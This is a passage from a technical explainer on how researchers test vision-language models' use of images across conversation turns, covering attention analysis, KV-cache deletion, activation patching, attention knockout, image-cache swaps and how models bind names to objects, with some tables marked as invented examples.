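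A token's position also affects its weight. *Attention Debiasing for Token Pruning in Vision Language Models* (2025) found that methods which select image tokens by attention favor those near the end of the image and those in blank padding. *ASAP* (2026) attributes the position bias to the way most models encode position, which tends to lower a score as the distance between two tokens grows. The top-left corner of a photo is farthest from the question, so it tends to get lower scores. Attention also varies by layer. In examples from *SAGE* (2026), the early and final layers attended to nearly the same spots for three different prompts, and only the middle layers' attention changed with the wording.

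### The older dispute over explanation

The debate over whether attention explains a model's output began well before today's VLMs. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) studied small text models in which a recurrent network processed the words and a single attention layer weighted them. They compared the attention weights with other measures of importance, such as how much the output changed when they removed a word, and found mostly weak correlations. They could also change the weights without changing the prediction. For one negative film review, the trained model attended to "waste", but attending to "was" instead gave the same output.

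Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the altered weights, because a model learns its attention together with its other parameters and weights picked separately for each text don't belong to any trained model. Attention could also be one valid explanation among several. In their own tests, learned weights carried information. A simpler model that processed each word without its context scored 0.905 on film reviews with the trained model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with weights from a model trained to attend differently.

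In Jain and Wallace's classification tasks, attention agreed fairly well with gradient-based importance when the state at each position came only from the word at that position. The correlations were 0.65 to 0.81. When a recurrent network had mixed in the surrounding words, they were 0.47 or lower. VLMs also mix information between positions, so the lower correlations are the better guide to how well their attention weights match gradient-based importance.

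Recent single-question tests on VLMs also give mixed results. *Where Reliability Lives in Vision-Language Models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.001) between how concentrated a model's attention was and whether its answer was correct. Yet masking the top 30% of patches lowered accuracy by 8.2 to 11.3 points, so the models did need those patches. In *Attention Without Grounding* (2026), every medical VLM failed at least one test of whether its heat maps matched the relevant region or whether that region affected the answer.

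### Does attention now predict what later turns need?

Those studies test whether attention explains the current answer. In a conversation, later questions may be about something else in the photo, such as a clock that nobody mentions until the fifth question. Chen and colleagues tested whether attention during the first question predicts which parts of a photo will be useful later.

They used VisDial, a dataset of conversations about photos with ten rounds, each consisting of a question and an answer. The model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, read the same fixed history in every run. For 200 dialogues, the researchers divided the photo into a 4×4 grid and recorded how much attention each region got from the first question, using the per-layer normalisation from the mug example. They then made one region's cache entries unreadable and measured how well the model predicted the reference answers in rounds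 two to ten. The usefulness of region *r* is

$$U_r = \bar{L}(\text{without } r) - \bar{L}(\text{full cache})$$

where *L̄* is the average negative log-likelihood (NLL), a score of how unlikely the model finds the reference answer. Lower is better, and an increase of 0.1 means that the model gives each word of the answer about 10% less probability on average.

The rank correlation between attention and later usefulness was −0.103 (95% interval −0.147 to −0.048). It was −0.034 on an 8×8 grid, and the result on a 2×2 grid was inconclusive. The correlation ranged from −0.084 to −0.111 when using only the last layer or other ways of averaging the layers.

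Regions may be useful only in combination, so the researchers also kept several at a time and deleted the rest. They chose which to keep by attention, at random, or by the measured usefulness *U*. Choosing by *U* serves only as a control, because it requires the later answers. The table shows each method's NLL minus that of random choice on the 4×4 grid, so a positive number is worse than random.

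| Share of regions kept | Chosen by attention | Chosen by measured usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | +0.053 | −0.197 |
| 50% | +0.062 | −0.166 |
| 75% | +0.027 | −0.110 |

Some regions clearly mattered more than others, since the control did much better than chance. Attention from the first question just didn't identify them.

The correlation of −0.103 is weak, and one badly placed region could produce it without models systematically ignoring what they will need. If the region with the most attention were always the least useful, and the other fifteen were in random order, the expected correlation would be −0.18. Chen and colleagues found a region of roughly this kind. In 152 of the 200 dialogues, the first region in the cache got the most attention, and removing such hotspots improved the later answers. When the researchers flipped the photo, the highest attention stayed with the cache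 position instead of moving with the content. Closeness to the question can't explain this, because the first region is the farthest away.

The weak link may also have a more ordinary cause. The model attends to the object that the first question asks about, and its reply often includes what the user wanted to know. It can then answer later questions with less attention to the object's region of the image.

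The researchers repeated the test with Idefics3-8B, a VLM from another family. The correlations were more negative, at −0.576, −0.263 and −0.113 on the 2×2, 4×4 and 8×8 grids, and choosing regions by attention did worse than choosing at random in every comparison. In 190 of the 200 dialogues, the most attended region was at one end of the image's tokens. But this model's average score improved when it couldn't read the photo at all, so it is a poor test of which parts of the photo are useful, and the Qwen result is more informative.

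This evidence covers attention during the first question but only the answers to later ones, so it doesn't show that the model attends to the wrong mug when the user asks "what colour is mine?"

### Deleting what the first question ignored

Long conversations fill up memory, so many systems save space by deleting cache entries. Most entries eventually fall out of use. Bui and colleagues ran Qwen3-VL-4B on 98 long dialogues with text and images. In one example head, only 13.8% of tokens were still among the 256 most attended for any query at least 4,096 positions later. Image tokens fell out of use about as fast as text tokens. But it is hard to predict which few entries the model will need for a later question, and a deleted entry can't be recovered unless the software encodes the image again.

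Chen and colleagues compared five deletion methods on all 2,064 dialogues. The simplest keeps the image tokens that got the most attention from the first question. SnapKV pools attention over a window of recent tokens, NACL adds some random choices, LOOK-M merges entries instead of only dropping them, and PrefixKV keeps different amounts in different layers. As a control, they kept every image entry but stored it with fewer bits, using the same space as the deletion methods. The table shows the increase in NLL relative to the full cache.

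| Method | Space of 25% of the entries | Space of 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
| Top attention in the first round | +0.159 | +0.257 |
| SnapKV | +0.082 | +0.165 |
| NACL | +0.043 | +0.123 |
| LOOK-M | +0.021 | +0.080 |
| PrefixKV | +0.008 | +0.040 |
| All entries, fewer bits | +0.002 | +6.229 |

Storing everything at low precision did almost no harm at the larger size, but at the smaller size the stored numbers became too imprecise to use and the model failed, so this isn't a general solution.

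Most of the averages in the table look small because many of the questions don't need the photo. For each dialogue, the researchers measured visual dependence, the increase in NLL when the whole image was unreadable. In a quarter of the dialogues it was negative, so the model did better without the photo. Deleting image entries with LOOK-M or PrefixKV improved the scores in the least dependent quarter, which fits Bui and colleagues' account of irrelevant tokens diluting attention. In the most dependent quarter, keeping only the 25% of image entries that received the most attention raised NLL by 0.417, more than twice the overall average. Deletion can also look harmless because the assistant has already stated the needed fact, as Chen and colleagues showed in a separate experiment.

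The damage grew as the conversation went on. With the simplest method and 12.5% of the entries, the loss was 0.008 in the first round and 0.289 in the tenth. All the other deletion methods also did more damage in later rounds than in the first. But in ConvBench, whose three-round dialogues begin with a question about what is in the image, most of the damage came at the start.

The researchers read the answers in 14 of the most dependent dialogues. The most common error was to deny that something was in the picture after its cache entries had been deleted. In the mug conversation, a model that had lost the entries for the green mug might answer that there was only one mug on the table. The model also wrote its own answers in all 516 dialogues of the most dependent quarter. With the full cache, 53.1% of its later answers matched the reference exactly, compared with 46.0% to 51.4% when the deletion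 methods kept a quarter of the entries.

An early mistake can also persist through a new question when the model has lost most of its image tokens. *Accelerating Multimodal Large Language Models with Prior-Corrected Token Reduction* (2026) gives hand-picked two-round examples in which FastV, a method that uses attention to decide which image tokens to keep, deletes most of them in LLaVA-1.5-7B. In one example, the model swapped the texts of two road signs in its first answer and again in its second.

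### Reasoning that crowds out the image

Models that reason at length before answering put much more text between the image and the next question. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Keep the Reasoning, Read the Image*, tested Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking on charts. The user first asked a question that required reasoning, then a simpler one about what the same chart showed. The cache could hold an average of 256 entries per attention head, shared between image and text. To choose which entries to delete, they used DBTrimKV, a method from Bui and colleagues that uses small trained networks instead of current attention to predict how long each entry will stay useful.

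Even so, the average number of image entries held by each head fell from 184.5 after the model read the prompt to 12.5 by the end of the first answer, when 97.9% of the image's entries were gone. Compared with the full cache, accuracy on the simpler question dropped by 8.3 points when it was asked directly and by 24.3 points when it was asked after the reasoning. In one example, the model reasoned for 3,257 tokens about the top panel of a chart and then, when asked about the bottom panel, gave axis labels that weren't in the chart. Chat templates that later remove the reasoning text wouldn't restore the lost image entries.

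Reserving space for the image improved accuracy more than enlarging the shared space. Accuracy after the reasoning was 61.3%. Adding 128 entries per head to the shared space raised it to 71.3%, while reserving the same number for the image raised it to 79.0%. When the model started with the same image entries but could delete them, accuracy reached only 68.7%. Every version read the same first answer, so these comparisons isolate the cause well.

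The choice of which image entries to keep mattered less. A random selection of the same size reached 78.2%, close to the 79.0% for the selection by DBTrimKV's own scores. But on a benchmark whose questions are printed inside the image, random selection scored 35.7% and DBTrimKV's selection 55.3%. There the model had to keep particular patches to read the question. Wang and colleagues also report that their full system, which keeps the image in ordinary computer memory and fetches parts of it when needed, brought no gain on VisDial's short answers.

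### What attention is still good for

Attention is most informative when measured in single heads and for the current question. In *Mechanistic Insights into Functional Sparsity in Multimodal LLMs via CoRe Heads*, Sun, Qiu and colleagues (2026) scored each head by how much attention the question's words gave to the region human annotators had marked as relevant. This score is *A(G)* with a known target and no averaging over heads. In Qwen3-VL-4B, about 30 heads scored highly on four different benchmarks of photos, videos and documents. Switching off the top 5% of heads lowered performance on long documents considerably, while switching off low-ranked heads had little effect. Averaging over all heads would have hidden these few, because many others attend broadly or to sinks.

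Attention can also help diagnose an error. Gupta and colleagues gave models a photo and a caption that disagreed about where an object was, and asked where each placed it. LLaVA-OneVision 7B got both right in only 21.3% of cases, and it attended mostly to the caption even while describing the photo. When the researchers boosted attention to the image or the caption at the word that depended on it, the score rose to 49.8%. Boosting attention to the image throughout the answer lowered the score to 8.6%. Similarly, Kang and colleagues improved results slightly by moving attention from sinks to the rest of the image in selected heads, but doing this in all heads at once left LLaVA-1.5-7B unable to answer.

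Training can produce much more reliable attention maps. *Decompose, Look, and Reason* (2026) describes a model with a trained component that uses attention to select image regions. Masking those regions lowered the model's score on a visual search benchmark by 47.3 points, while masking the same number of random regions lowered it by 6.1. Researchers can also compare attention to a target object with and without earlier questions in the prompt, as in *Read Together, Answer Apart* (2026).

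In the mug conversation, a researcher could mark the left mug in the photo and find the heads that attend to it from "mine" in the last question. Those heads might link the word to the object. To test whether the answer "red" depends on them, the researcher would have to change what the heads do.

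## Testing causes by patching, blocking and swapping internal states

Activation patching, attention knockout and image-KV swaps change a model's internal states without changing its text input, so any change in the answer comes from the intervention.

### Copying a state between two runs

Activation patching comes from research on text-only language models. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, credit it to a 2020 study by Jesse Vig and colleagues and a 2022 study of factual recall by Kevin Meng and colleagues. It needs two prompts with different answers, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" (Paris) and "The Colosseum is in" (Rome), and three runs:

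1. In the source run, the model reads one prompt, and the software saves its internal states.
2. In the target run, the model reads the other prompt, and the researcher records its answer.
3. In the patched run, the model reads the target prompt again, but at one place the software overwrites its state with the one saved from the source run. Everything after that point is computed with the copied state.

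The copied state may be the residual stream at one token and layer, or the output of one attention head or feed-forward network. If the model now outputs "Paris" for the Colosseum prompt, the copied state carried information that distinguishes the two landmarks. Researchers usually repeat the third run for many layers and positions to see where copying has an effect.

The choice of prompts limits what activation patching can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) explains that two prompts naming different landmarks would help locate the states that hold the landmark, while an English prompt and its Italian translation would help locate those that hold the language. Patching doesn't reveal the parts of the network that handle what the two prompts share, such as the fact that both ask for a place.

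### A mug test with four possible answers

For the mug conversation, a single change between source and target isn't enough to show what a copied state carries. Suppose both runs use the same photo, with a red mug on the left and a green mug on the right, and only the user's claim changes from "left" to "right". If a copied state turns the answer from red to green, it may have carried the colour green, or it may have carried the location, which the model then used to find the colour of the mug on the right.

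Changing the photo as well separates the two cases:

| Conversation | Photo | The user writes | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | left red, right green | "mine is the one on the left" | red |
| Source | left blue, right yellow | "mine is the one on the right" | yellow |

In both conversations the assistant replies "Nice mug!", so nobody names a colour before the user asks "what colour is mine?" The researcher copies states from the source conversation into the target conversation, and each possible answer has its own meaning:

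| Answer | Effect of the copied states |
|---|---|
| Red | none that changed the answer |
| Yellow | they supplied the source answer, so the model copied the colour |
| Green | they moved the pointer to the right, and the model took the colour from the target photo |
| Blue | they replaced the image content, and the model still looked on the left |

The layer at which a state is patched also matters. Copying the state of "right" over that of "left" at the input to the first layer is the same as editing the word, so green is expected and tells us little. Patching the last token in the final layers is expected to give yellow whichever route the model used, because the model is about to produce its answer there. The patches between these two extremes are the informative ones. The following counts, for 100 pairs of conversations and a model with 36 layers, are invented.

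| States copied | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All image tokens, layer 15 | 28 | 1 | 70 | 1 |
| "the one on the right", layer 15 | 30 | 62 | 1 | 7 |
| Last token before the answer, layer 34 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 96 |

These results would mean that the model usually still takes the colour from the photo after layer 15, and mostly uses the user's words to work out where in the photo to look. In seven cases, the model's internal states for those words would also have contained the colour, although nobody had written it.

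An answer of "green" doesn't show whether the model stored a fixed location or searched again for the leftmost or rightmost mug. The earlier swap, with an extra blue mug further to the left, can distinguish these possibilities.

The two conversations have to line up token by token, which requires photos of the same size and words that split into the same number of tokens. A researcher should also run the two remaining combinations normally (the target photo with "right" and the source photo with "left"). If the model can't answer "green" and "blue" in those runs, the absence of these answers after a patch is not evidence about what the patched state does. Colours and sides should change from pair to pair, in case the model is biased toward answering "red".

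### Scoring a patch

Counting answers misses patches that move the model only part of the way. Researchers therefore often use logits, the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. Let Δ be the logit of the source answer minus that of the target answer, here yellow minus red. The normalised recovery score is

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}$$

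A score of 0 means the patch did not change this difference, and a score of 1 means it fully reproduced the source run's difference. The logits below are invented.

| Run | Red | Green | Blue | Yellow | Yellow minus red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 10 | 6 | 4 | 4 | −6 |
| Source | 5 | 4 | 6 | 9 | +4 |
| Patch A | 8 | 6 | 4 | 7 | −1 |
| Patch B | 6 | 11 | 4 | 5 | −1 |

For both patches, *R* = (−1 + 6) / (4 + 6) = 0.5. After patch A, the model still answers red, but the logit for yellow is much closer to the logit for red. After patch B, the model answers green, and *R* is 0.5 mainly because the logit for red has fallen. A researcher who looked only at *R* would think patch B had half-copied the colour, when it had moved the pointer.

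Heimersheim and Nanda trust the logit difference more than any other measure, but for this reason they also recommend checking the logits of the individual answers. Probabilities can mislead in another way, because adding 2 to an answer's logit may raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

### Blocking attention

Attention knockout cuts the connection between two sets of tokens without changing their stored states. Before a head turns its attention scores into weights, the software adds minus infinity to the scores it wants to block. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the blocked weights become zero and the others grow to keep the total at one. The head therefore takes in nothing from the photo's tokens and more from all the others, as also happens when researchers block an attention sink.

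Osaka and colleagues block attention to the photo in every head during two-turn conversations. They can block it for the tokens of the current question, the answer, or both, starting at a chosen layer or partway through the answer. The first turn always keeps its access to the photo, so its text states may contain visual information that later tokens can still access.

They measure the effect as the knockout loss, which is the drop in accuracy:

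$$\Delta_{\text{KO}} = A_{\text{base}} - A_{\text{KO}}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers 90 of 100 questions about a mug correctly in a baseline run and 72 in a knockout run, where its answer tokens can't attend to the photo. The loss is 18 percentage points. If blocking the question tokens from attending to the photo in both runs lowers the scores to 80 and 50, the loss grows to 30 points. The larger loss would suggest that the question tokens normally pick up something from the photo that helps when the answer tokens can't attend to it.

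If the model depends on the photo at this stage, a knockout at both the question and the answer should make it fail, whether it searches for the left mug again or follows a stored pointer. If it can use a colour held in the text, it should still succeed. Success wouldn't show whether somebody wrote the colour or it was present only in the model's internal states for the text.

Chen and colleagues instead block at the cache, making chosen entries unreadable to all later tokens while keeping the cache's length and every token's position the same. Removing the entries and closing the gap would also have changed the distances between the remaining tokens, and attention depends on those distances.

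### Swapping the photo in the cache

When a knockout lowers accuracy, the model may have needed the photo, or the unusual block may have disrupted the model. An image-KV swap is a more specific test because researchers can predict which wrong answer the model should give.

Osaka and colleagues first run the model on the same opening turn with a different photo, called the donor. They then copy the donor photo's keys and values, at every layer, into the original conversation. The text of the first turn, the current question and any part of the answer already written keep the states computed with the original photo. In the mug test, copying the source photo's keys and values into the target conversation should make the model answer "blue" if it reads the photo again. The user's claim in the source conversation doesn't affect this result, because it came after the photo and the causal mask kept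 it out of the photo's states.

A swap's effect is the change in how often the model gives the donor's answer. For example, if the donor's answer is "blue" and the model gives it in 40 of 100 runs with the swap and 3 of 100 without it (invented numbers), the change is 37 percentage points. The runs without a swap are needed because the model can also give the donor's answer by mistake.

The researchers used images of coloured shapes and asked how many shapes of one colour a given quarter contained. In the donor images, they recoloured shapes so that the correct count changed. The swaps moved answers towards the donor's count when they came before the model had written down the colours. Two controls make that result easier to trust:

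- A self-swap replaces the photo's entries with newly computed entries for the same photo. The continuation was the same, token for token, in all 59 cases checked, so the copying itself did no harm.
- An unrelated swap uses a donor in which only an object elsewhere in the image has a new colour. Accuracy fell by 1.2 points (95% interval −2.3 to 4.6) when the question tokens could attend to the image, and didn't change when they couldn't. Inserting the entries of a slightly different image therefore didn't disrupt the model much.

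Even when no swap was made, running the model through the swap software sometimes produced different text from ordinary generation. The final answer was the same in 185 of 189 cases, but the full text was identical in only 142. The researchers therefore compared each swap with a baseline run through the same software without a swap, rather than with the model's ordinary output.

An image-KV swap replaces everything the model stores about the photo only if all of that information is in the KV cache. In a hybrid model such as Qwen3.5, the recurrent layers would still hold a state computed from the old photo.

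### Where the image enters the model

For text, researchers can change a word in the prompt. For an image, they first have to find the point at which visual information reaches the language model, and this differs between architectures. Liu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, wrote separate patching code for four families of models:

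| Models | How the image enters | Where to corrupt it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | image tokens join the text in one sequence | those tokens, before the first layer |
| LLaVA-v1.6, InternVL3 | a small network converts encoder features into tokens | the converted tokens |
| Llama-3.2-Vision | separate cross-attention layers, 8 of 40, read the image | the visual states that those layers read |

In their tests, each with a single yes-or-no question about an object, they added random noise with three times the standard deviation of the clean tokens to all visual tokens. They then restored one attention or feed-forward block at a time from a clean run. Before relying on this method, they checked that the noise had reduced accuracy in all five models to close to the 50% expected from guessing. This check is particularly useful for Qwen3-VL, which also adds encoder features to its image tokens in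 the first three layers. If those features stayed clean, the model might still have a usable image despite the noise at the input.

Noise can also produce states unlike any the model normally computes. Zhang and Nanda compared adding noise with replacing words in text models, such as changing "Eiffel Tower" to another landmark. In GPT-2 XL, one group of feed-forward layers looked two to five times as important for recalling facts with noise as with replacement. They suspect that noise disrupts parts of the model's normal processing, and they recommend replacement. They don't claim that noise always inflates results, and on some arithmetic tasks replacement gave the sharper peak.

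Photos have no ready-made replacements, so *V-SEAM* (Wang, Hu and Jiang, 2025) used edited versions. A language model first rewrote a question about the photo, changing "red" to "green", for example. A segmentation tool then outlined the object, and an image editor changed only that area. The researchers reviewed the results and discarded about 10% because the edit had failed or changed something else. They kept only cases in which the model being tested was right about the original photo and wrong about the edited one. They then copied the model's internal states for the original photo into its run on the edited one, only at the tokens for the edited area.

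That selection makes a patch's effect easier to see, but it excludes cases where the model can answer without the edited area. The average effect therefore applies only to questions that depend on that part of the image. For the mugs, repainting would work better than noise because the image would still show two normal mugs.

### One position or many tokens

Studies of text models often patch only the last token of the prompt, where the model forms its answer. Two groups tried this on VLMs in 2026, and their results seem to conflict. Both showed models everyday objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue banana, and asked a single question about each.

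Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026), in *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, kept the question the same and copied states from a run with a yellow banana into a run with a blue one. They patched one layer, chosen based on where the image's colour overtook the usual colour among the model's candidate answers, which happened 36–71% of the way through the network. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, kept the photo the same and varied whether the question was about the object's colour in the picture or the usual colour of such objects. They patched the last token at every layer.

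| | Nooralahzadeh and colleagues | Lietzow and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between the runs | the photo | the question |
| Last token only | 0–1% of answers flipped | high recovery in the later layers |
| Text tokens only | 0–2% flipped | not the aim of the test |
| All tokens at one layer | 60–84% flipped | not the aim of the test |

Both results can be right. In the first study, the image tokens still encoded a blue banana after a text-only patch, so later layers could read the blue again and override the patch. In the second, both runs had the same photo but differed in which source the model should use for its answer. If the photo comes before the question in a model with a causal mask, the photo's states are identical in both runs, and patching them would change nothing. The difference in the question does affect the last token's state, and most of the recovery appeared in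 a stretch of layers beginning 52–76% of the way through the network.

Patching the last token also has to work by the final layer, because the model computes its first answer token from that position's final state. Copying that state reproduces the source run's prediction in any model, but the layer at which recovery begins varies. Lietzow and colleagues acknowledge that looking only at this position may underestimate parts of the model that work earlier, for instance on the image tokens.

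The 60–84% flip rate from patching all tokens is less informative than it looks, because replacing the states at every position in one layer makes all later layers compute the same states as in the source run. Some answers didn't flip because the model had already called the blue banana yellow before patching, or because it switched to a third answer.

Patching only the image tokens produced 97–101% of the full effect in the smaller LLaVA models and DeepSeek-Janus, and 100% in the three largest models. In Qwen2-VL 7B, however, patching all tokens flipped 82 of 100 answers, patching image tokens alone flipped 57, and patching text tokens alone flipped none. If the text states had played no part, patching the image tokens alone should have flipped about 82. Some of the old colour had probably already reached the text, but it affected answers only when the image tokens no longer conflicted with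 the patch. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues also think that this model moves some visual information into text positions, which fits poorly with their broader statement that text tokens contribute nothing.

The same problem could arise in the mug test. Patching a single image token may fail because neighbouring tokens still encode the red mug, and patching the word "left" may fail because the states for "the one on the" or the question already contain the location. Researchers can first copy the states for the whole mug or the whole phrase, then narrow the patch. To find which later part of the model uses a copied state, they can use path patching, which sends the state to only one chosen component while everything else runs as before.

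### When nothing happens

According to *PatchLens* (2026), a guide to these methods for non-experts, an unchanged answer means that the relevant information "was encoded elsewhere". This conclusion is too strong, because a state may be part of what the model needs yet have no effect on its own.

Heimersheim and Nanda explain this with two simple circuits. In the first, the model needs both of two components, so restoring only one of them in a damaged run doesn't bring back the answer. In the second, either component is enough, so damaging one of them in a working run doesn't change the answer. Researchers need both kinds of test because restoring a state tests whether it is sufficient in that setting, while damaging it tests whether it is necessary.

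To find the colour of "mine" in the photo, the model must use both the location and the image content. If an ordinary test restored only one of these to a damaged conversation, the model might still fail. The main advantage of the four-answer test is that both conversations are intact, so changing only one of the two gives a recognisable answer, green or blue.

Alternative routes are harder to deal with. If the assistant had replied "The red one, got it", the model could answer from either the photo or that text when the other was blocked. Some attention heads also act as backups when another head stops working. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a study in which such backups replaced about 70% of the lost effect. At that rate, removing a head that normally adds 2 to the logit for "red" would lower the logit by only 0.6, which understates the head's contribution.

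One remedy is to block both routes together. Chen and colleagues compare the negative log-likelihood *L* of the next answer in four conditions: with the full cache, without the image entries *V*, without the assistant's earlier text *A*, and without either. Their interaction score is

$$I = L(-V,-A) - L(-V) - L(-A) + L(\text{full})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *L* is 0.5 with everything available, 0.6 without the image, 0.6 without the assistant's text, and 1.9 without either. Then *I* = 1.9 − 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.2. Removing either source alone raises *L* by 0.1, but removing both raises it by 1.4, so each source can largely replace the other. The score doesn't show which fact they share. Identifying it requires histories in which the assistant states some facts and leaves out others.

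Overlap of this kind is common inside VLMs too. When Liu, Zhong and colleagues restored a whole group of components at once, the effect was, on average, only 32% of the sum of their separate effects. Adding up individual patching scores can therefore greatly overstate what the components do together.

A knockout can also change individual answers and still produce an average loss of zero, because ten answers that become wrong cancel out ten that become right. Even if none of 100 independent answers changes, the true rate of change could be as high as 3.6%, the upper end of the exact 95% confidence interval.

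### Unusual states and chance findings

Interventions can also produce effects that have little to do with how a model normally works. After an image-KV swap, the image states come from one scene and the text states from another, a combination that ordinary processing never produces. Blocking attention to the image may also cause unusual behavior. When Osaka and colleagues blocked it during the question and again from early in the answer onward, every response in one set of counting problems was "0". The drop in accuracy there reflects one repeated mistake, so it is a poor measure of how much visual information the model had kept.

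When researchers remove an attention head by setting its output to zero, they may create a state that the rest of the network has never processed. Wang, Hu and Jiang use a less disruptive replacement, the average output of the other heads in the same layer. Copying a state from a similar, natural prompt is usually even less disruptive, because the model computed that state itself.

A random control shows whether the choice of components matters. Liu, Zhong and colleagues scaled down the components that their patching had linked to hallucination (reporting objects that aren't in the picture), which cut hallucination by 40–76%. Scaling down the same number of random components in three models raised hallucination slightly in two and by 7.2 points in Llama-3.2, so the reduction depended on which components they weakened. For heads that seem to link "mine" to the left mug, the matching control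 would be the same number of random heads, preferably from the same layers.

With hundreds of heads to choose from, some will look important by chance in any set of examples. Researchers guard against this by choosing components on one set of pairs and testing them on another. Liu, Zhong and colleagues used 1,000 questions to find their components, 100 others to choose how strongly to scale them, and another 400 for the final result. In the mug test, the held-out pairs should include new photos, colours and wordings. Otherwise researchers could mistake a head that responds to the word "left" for one that tracks the user's mug.

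Experiments across turns also have to control the text of the conversation. If a patch changes the assistant's first reply, the second question follows a different history, and the researcher can't tell whether the patched state or the new words caused the later answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this by using teacher forcing to fix the replies, so their results apply to conversations with fixed replies. When a model writes its own replies, an early intervention can also affect later answers by changing those replies.

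## How a name is tied to an object

A model that reads "Ann has the red mug and Ben has the green one" needs an internal record of which colour goes with which person, because the same people and colours could also describe a room where Ann has the green mug. Producing that record is called the binding problem. According to *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026), vision-language models are markedly worse at it than people, especially in cluttered scenes and when objects share features. In one example, models asked about one block of a visual puzzle described it and parts of the neighbouring blocks as a single object.

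The pairing of a name with an object is new in each prompt, so the model can't have learned it in training and must record it in its internal states as it reads. The experiments in this section all looked for that record within a single prompt, and none followed a referent from one conversation turn to another.

### Content plus a tag

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave text-only models prompts that place Alice in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, then ask which city Bob lives in. They proposed that the model gives each pair an abstract tag, called a binding ID, and adds it to the states of both words:

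$$\Gamma_E(e,k) = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad \Gamma_A(a,k) = f_A(a) + b_A(k)$$

Here *e* is the person, *a* is the country and *k* is the number of the pair. The content vector *f* depends only on the word, and the tag vector *b* depends only on the pair. To answer a question about Bob, the model finds the country whose tag matches Bob's.

The researchers tested three predictions, mostly on LLaMA-30B:

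- **Replacing a word's state.** Suppose another prompt has Peru in its second pair. Its state there contains the content "Peru" and the tag for pair two. Copying it over the state of "Thailand" should move Bob to Lima, although Bob's own state is unchanged. Swaps of this kind had the predicted effect.
- **Moving a word.** If the model matches tags, changing the position codes so that the two countries trade places should not change the answers. It changed them very little, apart from a slight preference for countries placed later.
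- **Exchanging only the tags.** This should reverse the answers while leaving every word's content alone.

The third test requires the tag vectors, which can't be observed directly, so Feng and Steinhardt subtracted the average state of first-pair countries from the average state of second-pair countries. Averaging over 500 samples cancels out the content and leaves the difference between the two tags. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second country's state swaps their tags.

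When the researchers exchanged either the countries' tags or the people's, accuracy measured against the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they exchanged both, it returned to at least 97%, because each person's tag again matched the right country's. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect, so general disruption doesn't explain the result.

Tags from one task partly work in another. With three pairs in the prompt, accuracy was 88% with the task's own tag vectors and 71–87% in three cases with vectors from other tasks, compared with 33% for guessing. Vectors from a task with longer biographical descriptions reached only 47%. Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in every sufficiently large model they tested from two families, but in one question-answering task the model used a different mechanism.

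They froze all other states of the prompt during each swap, so their results describe how a model reads finished tags but provide little evidence of how it makes them.

### What the question uses to find its answer

A tag could be little more than an order number, such as "second pair". A model might also search for the name in the question. To find out which of these the final token uses, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, patched its state between two prompts:

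| Prompt | Pairs, in order | Question about | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Ann–ale, Joe–jam, Pete–pie, Tim–tea | Tim | tea |
| Source | Joe–ale, Ann–pie, Pete–jam, Tim–tea | Ann | pie |

After the patch, each kind of information leads to a different word in the target prompt. The order number "second" gives "jam" (positional retrieval), the name "Ann" gives "ale" (lexical retrieval), and a direct pointer to the word "pie" gives "pie", which the researchers call reflexive retrieval. Since "pie" is also the source prompt's answer, the researchers needed a separate check to tell a pointer from a finished answer.

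The experiments covered nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 2B, with lists of 20 groups of linked words, the order number almost alone determined the answer for the first and last groups. For groups in the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of answers. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the patched position, which suggests that the order number gave only an approximate location. The name and the direct pointer mattered more for these middle groups. A simulation that combined all three kinds of retrieval had 95% agreement with the model's predictions. Earlier evidence for order numbers, much of it from prompts with two or three groups, therefore doesn't carry over to long lists.

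The model needs the direct pointer because of the causal mask. In "Tim loves tea", the state of "Tim" can't contain the later word "tea". To answer "Who loves tea?", the model therefore can't search for a "Tim" labelled "tea" and needs a pointer from "tea" back to "Tim". In the mug conversation, the photo comes before the word "mine", so a later token also has to point back to the photo.

*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) describes how attention can follow a pointer. In a lookback, the model makes two copies of one piece of reference information. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token next to the information that may be needed, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at a later token. In an attention head, the pointer forms the query and the address forms the key. When they match, the head copies the payload to the later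 token.

In the stories, two characters each filled a container with a drink, and Llama-3-70B had to say what one character believed a container held. The model used two lookbacks in a row. The first used the character and container to fetch the drink's order number, and the second used that number to fetch the drink.

Patching the final token showed that the two steps happen at different layers. For example, when the right answer was "coffee" in the target story and "tea" in the source story, patches between layers 34 and 52 produced "beer", the drink in the target story at the source drink's order position. Patches after layer 56 produced "tea". So the final token first held a pointer to the drink's position and only later the drink itself. The effect was consistent over 80 pairs of stories, but each story had only two drinks, the case where order numbers work best.

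Prakash and colleagues suggest that models learn this method because they read a text before they know what the question will be. Storing an address beside each useful fact lets a model choose later which fact to use. In a conversation about a photo, a model also processes the earlier turns before it knows what later questions will be.

### Tags shared by a picture and a text

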